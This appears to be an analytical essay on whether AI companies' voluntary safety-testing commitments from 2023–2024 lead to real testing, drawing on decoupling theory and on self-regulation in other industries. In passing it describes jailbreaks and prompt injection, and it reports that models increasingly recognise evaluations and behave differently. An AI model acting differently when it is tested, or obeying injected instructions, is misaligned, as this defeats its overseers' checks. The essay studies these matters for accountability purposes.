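# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: Substantive Testing or Symbolic Compliance?

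## What the companies promised to test

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have promised governments that they will test their most capable models for serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, involve outside testers, and publish what the tests find. These commitments are voluntary. A company makes them in public, usually to a government, and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. The two most important sets date from July 2023, when seven companies signed at the White House, and May 2024, when sixteen signed at a summit in Seoul. The newest is a White House accord of September 2026, in which the leaders of six companies voluntarily promised internal controls and an outside auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

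Suppose a company signs such a promise in July and releases a new model in November, along with a report that has a chapter on biological weapons. The chapter is evidence that somebody ran a test. It is weaker evidence that the test was hard enough to find the danger, and it may not show whether the company would have held the model back after a bad result. Testing is substantive when the company carries it out as promised, the test can detect the danger in question, and the result can change a decision. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of a commitment with little or no change in conduct. The two can look much alike from outside a company, so it helps to know how testing works and exactly what the signatories (the companies that agreed to a given set of commitments) promised.

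### How a company tests a model before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a company usually runs a set of evaluations, which are standardised questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model could help cause severe harm. Testers might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw or plan a laboratory procedure, and compare its performance with that of human experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities worth testing, including cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, and the ability to do AI research or act without supervision.

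A high score on expert questions doesn't show whether a model would help an attacker who already has the internet. Researchers test this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, say, ordinary web search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution.

Red-teaming is less standardised. People or programs act as adversaries and try to make the model behave harmfully, for example by "jailbreaking" it, which means finding inputs that get around its safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, but the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of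 the first AI safety summit, warns that finding no problems through red-teaming does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the red team had little access or few resources.

Evaluations can also miss dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. The Singapore document states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. A company that promises only to test can therefore do so in good faith, find nothing and still release a dangerous model.

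Companies publish their results in a system card (some call it a "model card"), a report that accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. For one jailbreak test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI measured how often Astra refused a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether the model's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The card also covers work with an outside firm, Gray Swan, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

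How a company responds to such results depends on its safety framework, its published rules for assessing and handling severe risks from its models. Most frameworks centre on thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the company must respond in a stated way. The research non-profit METR, which proposed the idea in 2023, has collected the main examples. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of OpenAI's framework in which a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then may not release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

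In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both wrote the framework that defines this level and judged that Astra had reached it. The company responded by encrypting saved copies of the model, isolating it more strictly, monitoring its activity and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

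A third-party evaluator is any tester from outside the company, whether a government institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a specialist firm such as Gray Swan. Outside testers matter because they may see things that staff miss and have less reason to want a particular answer. But they depend on the company for access to the model, often before its release.

### The White House commitments of 2023

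On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

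The text contains eight promises. The companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, both internally and externally;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need in order to copy it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
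6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Testing comes up mainly in the promises on red-teaming and public reporting. Under the first, as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets it out, each company commits to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to draw on "independent domain experts" in doing so. The regime must give "significant attention" to five subjects:

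- how a model might lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- how it might help someone find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- what happens when it interacts with other systems and uses tools, including control of physical equipment;
- whether it can copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

This commitment is fairly specific about which subjects to test but vague about nearly everything else. "Drawing on independent domain experts" could describe months of work by a government laboratory or two weeks of consulting by three biologists. The text sets no minimum for time or access and no passing mark. Its preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before they reach the public, but none of the eight promises requires a company to delay or cancel a release after a bad result.

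The red-teaming promise is also looser about timing than the publicity suggested. The White House's September fact sheet described testing of AI systems "before their release", done partly by independent experts. The promise itself ties red-teaming to major public releases but sets no deadline for finishing it. The natural reading is that testing comes before release, since the reporting promise refers to tests of a model's fitness for deployment. Still, a company that finished red-teaming a week after launch could argue that it had complied with the wording.

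The reporting promise is the more checkable of the two. Companies must publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should contain:

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities;
- significant limitations in performance that bear on appropriate use;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
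- the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

Readers can at least see whether such a report exists. The main exception covers dangerous capabilities, which companies need disclose only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is justified in principle, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But the company decides what is responsible, so readers cannot tell whether it left something out for safety or for its own convenience.

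These promises apply only to models within a narrow scope. In the July text, promises that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. If a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 then released a much better one that only equalled GPT-4, the duty to red-team would not apply, even if the new model was the most dangerous the company had ever built. The duty also would not clearly cover a smaller model with unusual skill in biology, because such a model need not be more powerful "overall". The text includes no measure of power for deciding such cases.

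It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means July 2023, the clause limited companies' duties only briefly, since models soon surpassed GPT-4. If it means the release date, the threshold rises with every advance by a competitor, and the full duty falls on whichever company is about to take the lead.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September group, changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment". This covered a company behind the industry leaders whenever it produced a model more powerful than its own previous best, but still excluded smaller models and updates that added no overall power. The September version also weakened the red-teaming commitment by requiring companies to address the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities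 and use case". The announcement about Apple does not specify which version Apple signed.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories on their public disclosures. They point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. They also note that the commitments outlived President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor's administration rescinded.

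### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major commitments came out of international summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and companies backed a plan that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. On 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.

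The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. They included all seven companies that had signed at the White House in July 2023, and Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined later; the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported their addition on 7 February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit in Paris. With Nvidia, ten companies have signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

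The Seoul commitments linked test results to decisions, which the White House text did not. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. In outline, the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company must also set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard suffices, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

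That last promise is the strongest in either document, and it depends on the company's own judgments. A signatory chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government "as appropriate". It continues with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. Two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply. But it must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which ought to exclude the vaguest ones. The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and the reasons.

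The commitments are worded most cautiously on outside evaluators. Risk assessments should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent third-party evaluators or home governments. Under a later paragraph, companies should explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. Read literally, a company could satisfy that paragraph by stating that no external actors take part. However, the signatories also affirm in the document's opening that they will follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The opening does not specify how much access outsiders get, or when.

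The Seoul text is somewhat wider in scope than the July 2023 commitments because it covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Companies also agreed to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share more sensitive details with trusted actors such as home governments, again "as appropriate". No organization was assigned to check whether they did.

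| Commitments | Signatories | Main promises on testing | By when | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies | Internal and external red-teaming, and public reports, for models more powerful than the industry frontier | Immediately, until regulation replaced them | Nobody named |
| White House, September 2023 | Eight more companies | Similar duties, for models more powerful than the company's own best | Immediately, until regulation replaced them | Nobody named |
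| White House, July 2024 | Apple | The same set of commitments; scope clause not specified | No separate date | Nobody named |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, then four more by February 2025 | A safety framework with thresholds; no development or deployment if risk cannot stay below them | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Nobody named; companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part |

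## Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied organizations whose promises nobody checks closely, including schools, government agencies and large companies. Their central idea is decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but its daily work goes on much as before. They explain how this can happen without anybody lying, and their research suggests where to look for it in an AI company.

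### Legitimacy and the split between rules and work

Most of this research goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which separates an organization's formal structure from its day-to-day work. The formal structure consists of departments, job titles, programmes and written policies, along with the goals that connect them. The standard explanation, which drew on Max Weber, was that organizations build such structures to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who observed organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out and inspection was too vague to control much, so the growth of formal structures needed another explanation.

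Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt such rules to gain legitimacy, meaning that people inside and outside the organization accept it as properly run. Every society has shared beliefs about what a proper organization contains, for example that a large employer has a personnel department and a factory has safety rules. The two sociologists called these beliefs "myths", though they need not be false. People take the practices for granted as right, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. An organization that adopts them finds it easier to attract money and trust, and can defend itself when something goes wrong. One that leaves them out looks negligent, which is why a company needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them. Economic analyses that no one reads can still reassure investors and, after a failure, let managers show that they had been prudent.

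Organizations run into trouble when the structure outsiders expect of them interferes with their work. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a government's curriculum doesn't suit a school's pupils. Some expected activities cost money without improving what the organization produces. Outsiders may also want incompatible things, as when governments want an AI company to test carefully while customers and investors want the next model soon.

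An organization could face the conflict openly, but each way of doing so has a drawback. If it refuses the expected rules, it loses support. If it follows them rigidly and shuts out other demands, people soon notice that it can't cope. If it admits that its rules don't fit its work, it discredits them. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present arrangements are inadequate.

Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations usually keep the formal structure but let the actual work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and don't supervise them closely. Goals become vague or shift to something easier to meet, so hospitals promise to treat patients and say less about curing them. Data on results become hard to find. Because a serious inspection would expose the gap between structure and work, organizations keep inspections rare and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies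 and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since that is more stable than constant checking.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017) that an organization whose practices depart from its formal rules will try to avoid scrutiny or at least control it. The access an AI company gives third-party evaluators is therefore better evidence of whether it follows its commitments than the length of its system card. Restricted access alone is still weak evidence, because a company with nothing to hide may also limit access to prevent theft of its model or protect trade secrets.

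Organizations can decouple policy from practice without acting in bad faith. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling works only because most people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs, and those who publicly commit to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. For example, an AI company would decouple without anyone deciding to if its safety team wrote a framework that its product team never read.

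The 1977 article also suggests which activities are most prone to decoupling. When buyers can easily judge what an organization produces, they reward efficiency, and managers have to supervise the work closely. An organization whose results are hard to appraise, such as a school or research unit, depends more on appearing to be run properly. A frontier AI company does both kinds of work. Customers can tell within days whether a new model writes good code, but hardly anyone outside can tell whether the company tested it well for help with biological weapons. On this theory, decoupling should appear in safety testing long before it appears in the product.

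Meyer and Rowan developed this argument from work on schools and did not measure how common decoupling was. They also took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse than tightly run ones.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not complete

To measure decoupling, a researcher needs a policy and a practice that can both be counted, and share buybacks provide both. In a buyback, a company returns money to shareholders by buying its own shares. The board approves a plan to buy a certain number, the company announces it, and the share price usually rises. But the company is not obliged to buy any. In the 1980s, American investors were pressing companies to show that managers served shareholders, and announcing a buyback plan was one way to do so.

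In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 stock buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, a company bought 9% of the shares available under its plan each year. At that pace, it would have bought less than half of its announced shares after five years.

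The study's main interest was in which companies followed through. Managers might prefer to keep the cash under their own control, so Westphal and Zajac expected more decoupling where the chief executive dominated the board. They built an index of that dominance from four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors;
- how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office;
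- whether the chief executive also chaired the board;
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned.

They then compared companies, controlling for cash flow, debt, size and performance. Companies with more dominant chief executives bought fewer of the shares they had said they would buy. So did companies that shared directors with firms that had neglected their own plans, which suggests that executives learn from one another what they can get away with. The effect of shared directors was stronger where the chief executive was powerful.

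The effects were modest. Companies whose chief executive scored one standard deviation above average on the index bought about 0.4 percentage points less per year, against an average of 9%. Companies tied to firms that had bought none of their announced shares bought about two percentage points less per year than those tied to firms that had bought them all. These results support the theory about when decoupling becomes more likely, but they would be of little use for judging a single company.

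A company may also leave a buyback unfinished for innocent reasons, such as a rise in its share price or another need for the money. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are too random to explain the pattern across hundreds of firms. Their argument is persuasive about the pattern, but it does not establish how much of the shortfall was symbolic from the start. Other estimates of the shortfall are lower. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, cites one estimate that 43% of companies had bought less than their target within three years, so most had reached it. Another study he cites found that 27% had bought nothing within four years.

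One reason organizations announce plans they do not use is that the announcement itself benefits them. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations to study long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to the company's results. Their later buyback study reports that 54% of such plans led to no grants. Yet stockholders reacted well to symbolic adoption, which also deterred other reforms that would have done more to limit chief executives' control. If voluntary AI commitments work the same way, an empty promise does more harm than no promise because it takes the place of a stricter rule.

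The reward also depends on what people believe at the time. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes research that found investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as ideas about good corporate practice changed. Once a policy is respectable, companies can adopt it for the respect alone. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found signs of this: early adopters of incentive plans were more likely to adopt them sincerely, while later ones may have wanted legitimacy. By analogy, an AI company that signed once signing was normal deserves somewhat more suspicion than one that signed at the start. The analogy is loose, though, because the first signatories signed under pressure from the White House.

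Buybacks also offer some evidence that disclosure narrows the gap between what companies announce and what they do. From January 2004, American companies had to disclose in their quarterly reports how many shares they had bought. Simkovic tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that after 20 months companies had completed 80.3% of the average programme, compared with 62.6% for programmes before the rule. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of inspection, but part of the difference may come from measurement, because the earlier figure comes from other studies, which had to estimate purchases or rely on companies that volunteered their data. Disclosure is also better suited to share purchases, which are simple to count, than to testing, because a company can disclose that it ran forty tests without revealing whether any of them was good.

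### When a company follows the rule and misses the goal

A buyback plan fails in only one way: the company doesn't buy the shares. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this kind of case had distracted researchers from a more common and more consequential problem. They distinguished two gaps:

- **Policy–practice decoupling** is a gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does. An AI company promises to test every major model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test for a model that it wants to release quickly.
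- **Means–ends decoupling** is a gap between a practice that people carry out and the goal that it should serve. The company runs the biology test on every model, but the test consists of textbook questions and reveals little about whether the model would help an attacker.

The gap to expect depends on how closely outsiders check and how easily anyone can see whether the practice works. Policy–practice decoupling is easiest where outsiders trust an organization and leave it alone. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) explain the argument that organizations enjoyed this trust in the 1970s but have since lost much of it. Auditing has expanded since the 1980s, particularly in Britain and North America, and legal pressure pushes organizations to follow their policies, so more of them now do. But if nobody can observe whether a rule serves its purpose,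 staff may start working towards whatever the auditors count.

In Ramoglou and colleagues' long-running study of an international development charity, donors wanted proof that the charity managed its money well, so its British head office introduced a measure called "beneficiary statistics". The Asian office had been good at small projects designed for local conditions, but it took the measure seriously and began repeating existing projects to add a few thousand beneficiaries to the count. It avoided advocacy because the beneficiaries are hard to count. It also used the number of toilets as a stand-in for better health, and that number rose with hardly any sign that people were healthier. The director for Asia told the researchers that the result was a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us".

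A charity can check later whether people are healthier, but an AI company has few outcomes against which to check its tests for the most severe dangers, because the harm those tests should prevent may never have occurred. These are nearly ideal conditions for means–ends decoupling, in which a company runs its tests but they do little to serve their purpose. At the most closely watched companies, this is probably a more likely failure than skipping tests, because journalists and researchers would quickly notice a missing test. Skipped tests are a more plausible worry at signatories that attract little attention.

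Bromley and Powell predict three consequences when an organization tries to monitor work whose results are hard to see. Its internal structure grows more complex, it goes through repeated reforms, and it diverts resources from its core goals. An AI company might add committees and extra tiers of thresholds, change its safety framework every few months, and have safety researchers spend their days compiling system cards instead of looking for dangers or fixing them.

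Each of these signs can also appear in a company that is learning, since new dangers call for new tests, and the Seoul commitments allow for that. The reason for a change helps distinguish the two cases. A revision made after discovering that a test was too easy suggests learning, while one that nobody can connect to any finding, and whose benefit nobody can state, fits the prediction of perpetual reform.

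### How visible structures come to count as compliance

In both kinds of decoupling, people know what compliance would require. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, examines a case in which this was unclear. American civil-rights law banned discrimination at work but was vague about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as written anti-discrimination rules and equal-opportunity offices. Other employers copied them, and personnel specialists recommended them. In time, having these structures came to count as compliance. Edelman and several colleagues later found that federal judges, too, increasingly treated them as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

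Organizations could adopt the structures without changing their decisions. Westphal and Zajac describe an earlier study by Edelman and others of a small liberal arts college, where an affirmative-action officer issued policies that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over hiring and promotion. Overall, though, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise the 1992 study, the law led employers to change their structures and then their practices, even though employers had great influence over what counted as compliance.

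The AI commitments leave at least as much room for interpretation, and so far the companies have decided what they mean. If most of them publish a system card with a chapter on biological weapons, officials and journalists will start looking for that chapter, and a company that has one will seem to have complied. An outside scorer who gives a point for the chapter is in effect grading companies by a standard they set themselves. The score still has some value, since a company without the chapter has done even less, but a high score is only weak evidence that the tests are good.

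### When a policy adopted for show becomes real

Decoupling need not last. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) follows an American urban elementary school where accountability had existed mainly on paper and teachers had run their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal enforced the rules. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, and a long period of conflict followed. Hallett used the term "recoupling" for this process, in which a policy adopted for show comes to govern practice. At this school, it took someone with authority who meant to apply the policy as written.

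In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for appearances and continued to allocate money at their own discretion. They needed people who could operate the procedure convincingly, and the people they hired believed in it. As these employees grew in number and influence, the agency gradually began to follow its own rules.

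The same could happen in an AI company. An executive who sees the safety framework as public relations still has to hire people who can run dangerous-capability evaluations, and many of them will care about the results. They can object to a release, take their concerns outside the company or rise to positions where they make the decision. They can also lose the argument and leave, and the framework then stays hollow. Each study covers a single organization, so the two show that recoupling is possible but provide little evidence of how often it occurs. Voluntary chemical-industry and environmental programmes offer a longer record.

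*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, goes further in defending promises about social responsibility that companies do not yet keep. A company that announces an ideal gives its employees and critics a standard to hold it to, and its practice may then move closer to that ideal. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, they would promise less and might improve less. The Seoul commitments fit this description fairly well, since in May 2024 several signatories promised frameworks they had not yet written.

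This argument's weakness is that it can excuse any gap for any length of time. Meyer and Rowan were also less hopeful about promised reform, because it always places an organization's proper structure in the future. Deadlines make the dispute easier to settle. A company that promised a framework by February 2025 could fairly call it an aspiration in 2024. If the company still had no framework a year after the deadline, the promise had led to little action.

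Ramoglou and colleagues challenge decoupling theory by arguing that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only as a ceremony. Researchers usually assume instead that policymakers want organizations to do what the policy says. If American officials in 2023 mainly wanted to be seen acting on AI, a company that signed and changed little would have given them what they wanted. The lack of any monitoring mechanism fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a government that wanted real testing and had no law to compel it. The Bletchley plan for government testing counts against the first explanation.

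Ramoglou and colleagues limit this argument to auditing and accounting practices that turn organizational life into numbers, and they exclude ethical commitments such as protecting people or the environment. AI evaluations partly fit both categories, since they produce scores in order to prevent harm. Ramoglou and colleagues also warn that such games go wrong when an organization doesn't realize that a request was only ceremonial, because it may then carry out the ritual in earnest. So even a government that wanted only the appearance of testing could end up with real testing, or at least a lot of measurement.

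### Four questions to ask of an AI company

Whether a company "complied" is a vague question, and these theories make it possible to replace it with four narrower ones. The table shows what each reading would look like in practice and what evidence would count against it.

| Question | What symbolic compliance looks like | What substantive compliance looks like | Evidence against the symbolic reading | Evidence against the substantive reading |
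|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company adopt the policy? | A safety framework with thresholds so vague that nobody could say when a model had crossed one | A framework that names the dangers, the thresholds, the tests and the people who decide | The company binds itself to something costly that nobody had demanded | The company loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it |
| Did it carry out the practice? | Tests on some models only, or after release, described in general terms | Tests of every model within scope, before release, with enough time and access for outsiders | An outside tester confirms the dates, the access and the version of the model | A model within scope comes out untested, or differs materially from the version that staff tested |
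| Can the practice detect the danger? | Easy questions, few attempts, and no effort to draw out what the model can do | Difficult tasks with suitable tools, and a comparison with experts or with people who lack the model | The tests catch a dangerous ability that outsiders then confirm | Outsiders soon find a serious danger with ordinary methods that the company never tried |
| Does a bad result change a decision? | Release on schedule whatever the tests find | A delay, a restriction, stronger safeguards or a cancelled release | The company accepts a real cost, and records link its decision to the test | A model crosses a threshold and the company releases it without the promised response |

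Skipping promised tests is policy–practice decoupling, and running tests that could not detect the danger is means–ends decoupling. A company can also run competent tests, detect the danger and release the model anyway. Substantive testing therefore requires that the company run the tests, that the tests be able to detect the danger, and that the company act on the results. A published policy makes these conditions easier to check, but a company could in principle test well without one.

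The questions further down the table are harder for outsiders to answer. Anyone can read a framework. To find out whether staff ran the tests, a reader often has to take the company's word or find an outside tester who was there. Judging whether a test could detect a danger requires technical detail that a system card may leave out. Evidence that the tests affected a decision may appear only in internal messages and minutes. This makes it tempting to score companies on what they publish and treat the score as a measure of how they test.

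A missed danger does not prove that a safety test was for show, because good tests also miss things. It is fairer to compare the test's results with what competent testers could have found at the time. A company that has never delayed a model may have ignored its tests, or it may never have had a bad result. Nor does a delay prove that a company acted on its tests, since companies also postpone products that aren't ready to sell. A delay is good evidence when the company had set the threshold in advance, the result crossed it, and the company gave up something of value by responding.

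In the earlier example, a company signed in July and released a model in November with a chapter on biological weapons. The signature and the chapter show that the company adopted the commitment, and they are some evidence that staff ran a test. If an outside biologist confirms having had three weeks with the model before release, it is hard to argue that the company skipped the work. If the chapter reports only multiple-choice scores, readers still can't tell whether the model would help an attacker. If the model did well enough to cross a threshold in the company's framework, the relevant evidence is what the company did between getting that result and releasing the model.

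## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

Researchers have studied voluntary promises most thoroughly in polluting industries. From the late 1980s onwards, many companies joined environmental programmes, many others did not, and governments collected data on both. Researchers could therefore check whether members later behaved better than similar companies that had promised nothing. Nobody can yet make that comparison properly for AI safety testing, so these older programmes are the nearest guide.

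### Why members can look better when joining changes nothing

Comparing a voluntary programme's members with non-members can be badly misleading if cleaner plants are more likely to join, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Suppose ten plants make the same chemical. Five clean ones each emit 20 tonnes of pollution a year, and five dirty ones each emit 100. Four clean plants and one dirty plant join a programme, and none of them changes anything. Members now average 36 tonnes and non-members 84, so the programme appears to have cut pollution by more than half even though it had no effect on emissions.

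The bias can also make a programme look worse than it is. Nemati and colleagues (2019) point out that heavy polluters may seek an environmental certificate to reduce public pressure and inspections. If four dirty plants and one clean one had joined the programme in the example, it would have looked harmful even though it had no effect.

One remedy is to compare each plant with its own past. In the example nobody's emissions change, so the apparent benefit disappears. But this comparison doesn't help if the clean plants were already improving faster than the others before they joined. Researchers may therefore also match each member with similar non-members, or estimate how likely each company was to join and adjust for it. These methods can still miss differences that aren't in any database, such as how much a plant's manager cares about pollution.

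AI has the same problem. A company that already employs many safety researchers can spend less to meet a testing commitment than one that employs none. So if signatories turn out to test more than other developers, they might have done so without signing.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

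*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's programme that looks much like the AI commitments. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but not by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for doing so.

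Such a programme invites free-riding, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose an industry has 100 equal companies, and each clean-up costs the company $10 million but improves the whole industry's reputation by $50 million. If all 100 clean up, each spends $10 million and gains $50 million. But a company that cleans up alone spends $10 million and gains only $500,000, so each does better by leaving the work to the rest. A very large company may pay anyway because it has such a large share in the industry's reputation. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example.

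Membership can make free-riding easier, because outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad companies when every company displays the same badge. King and Lenox add that the programme existed to protect a reputation. A trade association can do that by changing what people think of the pollution, whereas fishermen who overfish lose their own catch. According to Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, these codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government regard as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

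To find out whether members had improved, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that manufacturing plants above a certain size must report to. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, then compared each plant's emissions with the level they predicted for a plant of its size and type in that year.

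King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with their own past. This was partly because few companies joined or left after 1990, which left little change to study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, but better evidence that it did little to reduce toxic emissions.

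Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but that doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than it had before, while the programme's members improved at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members improve more than members, by drawing critics' attention to the non-members.

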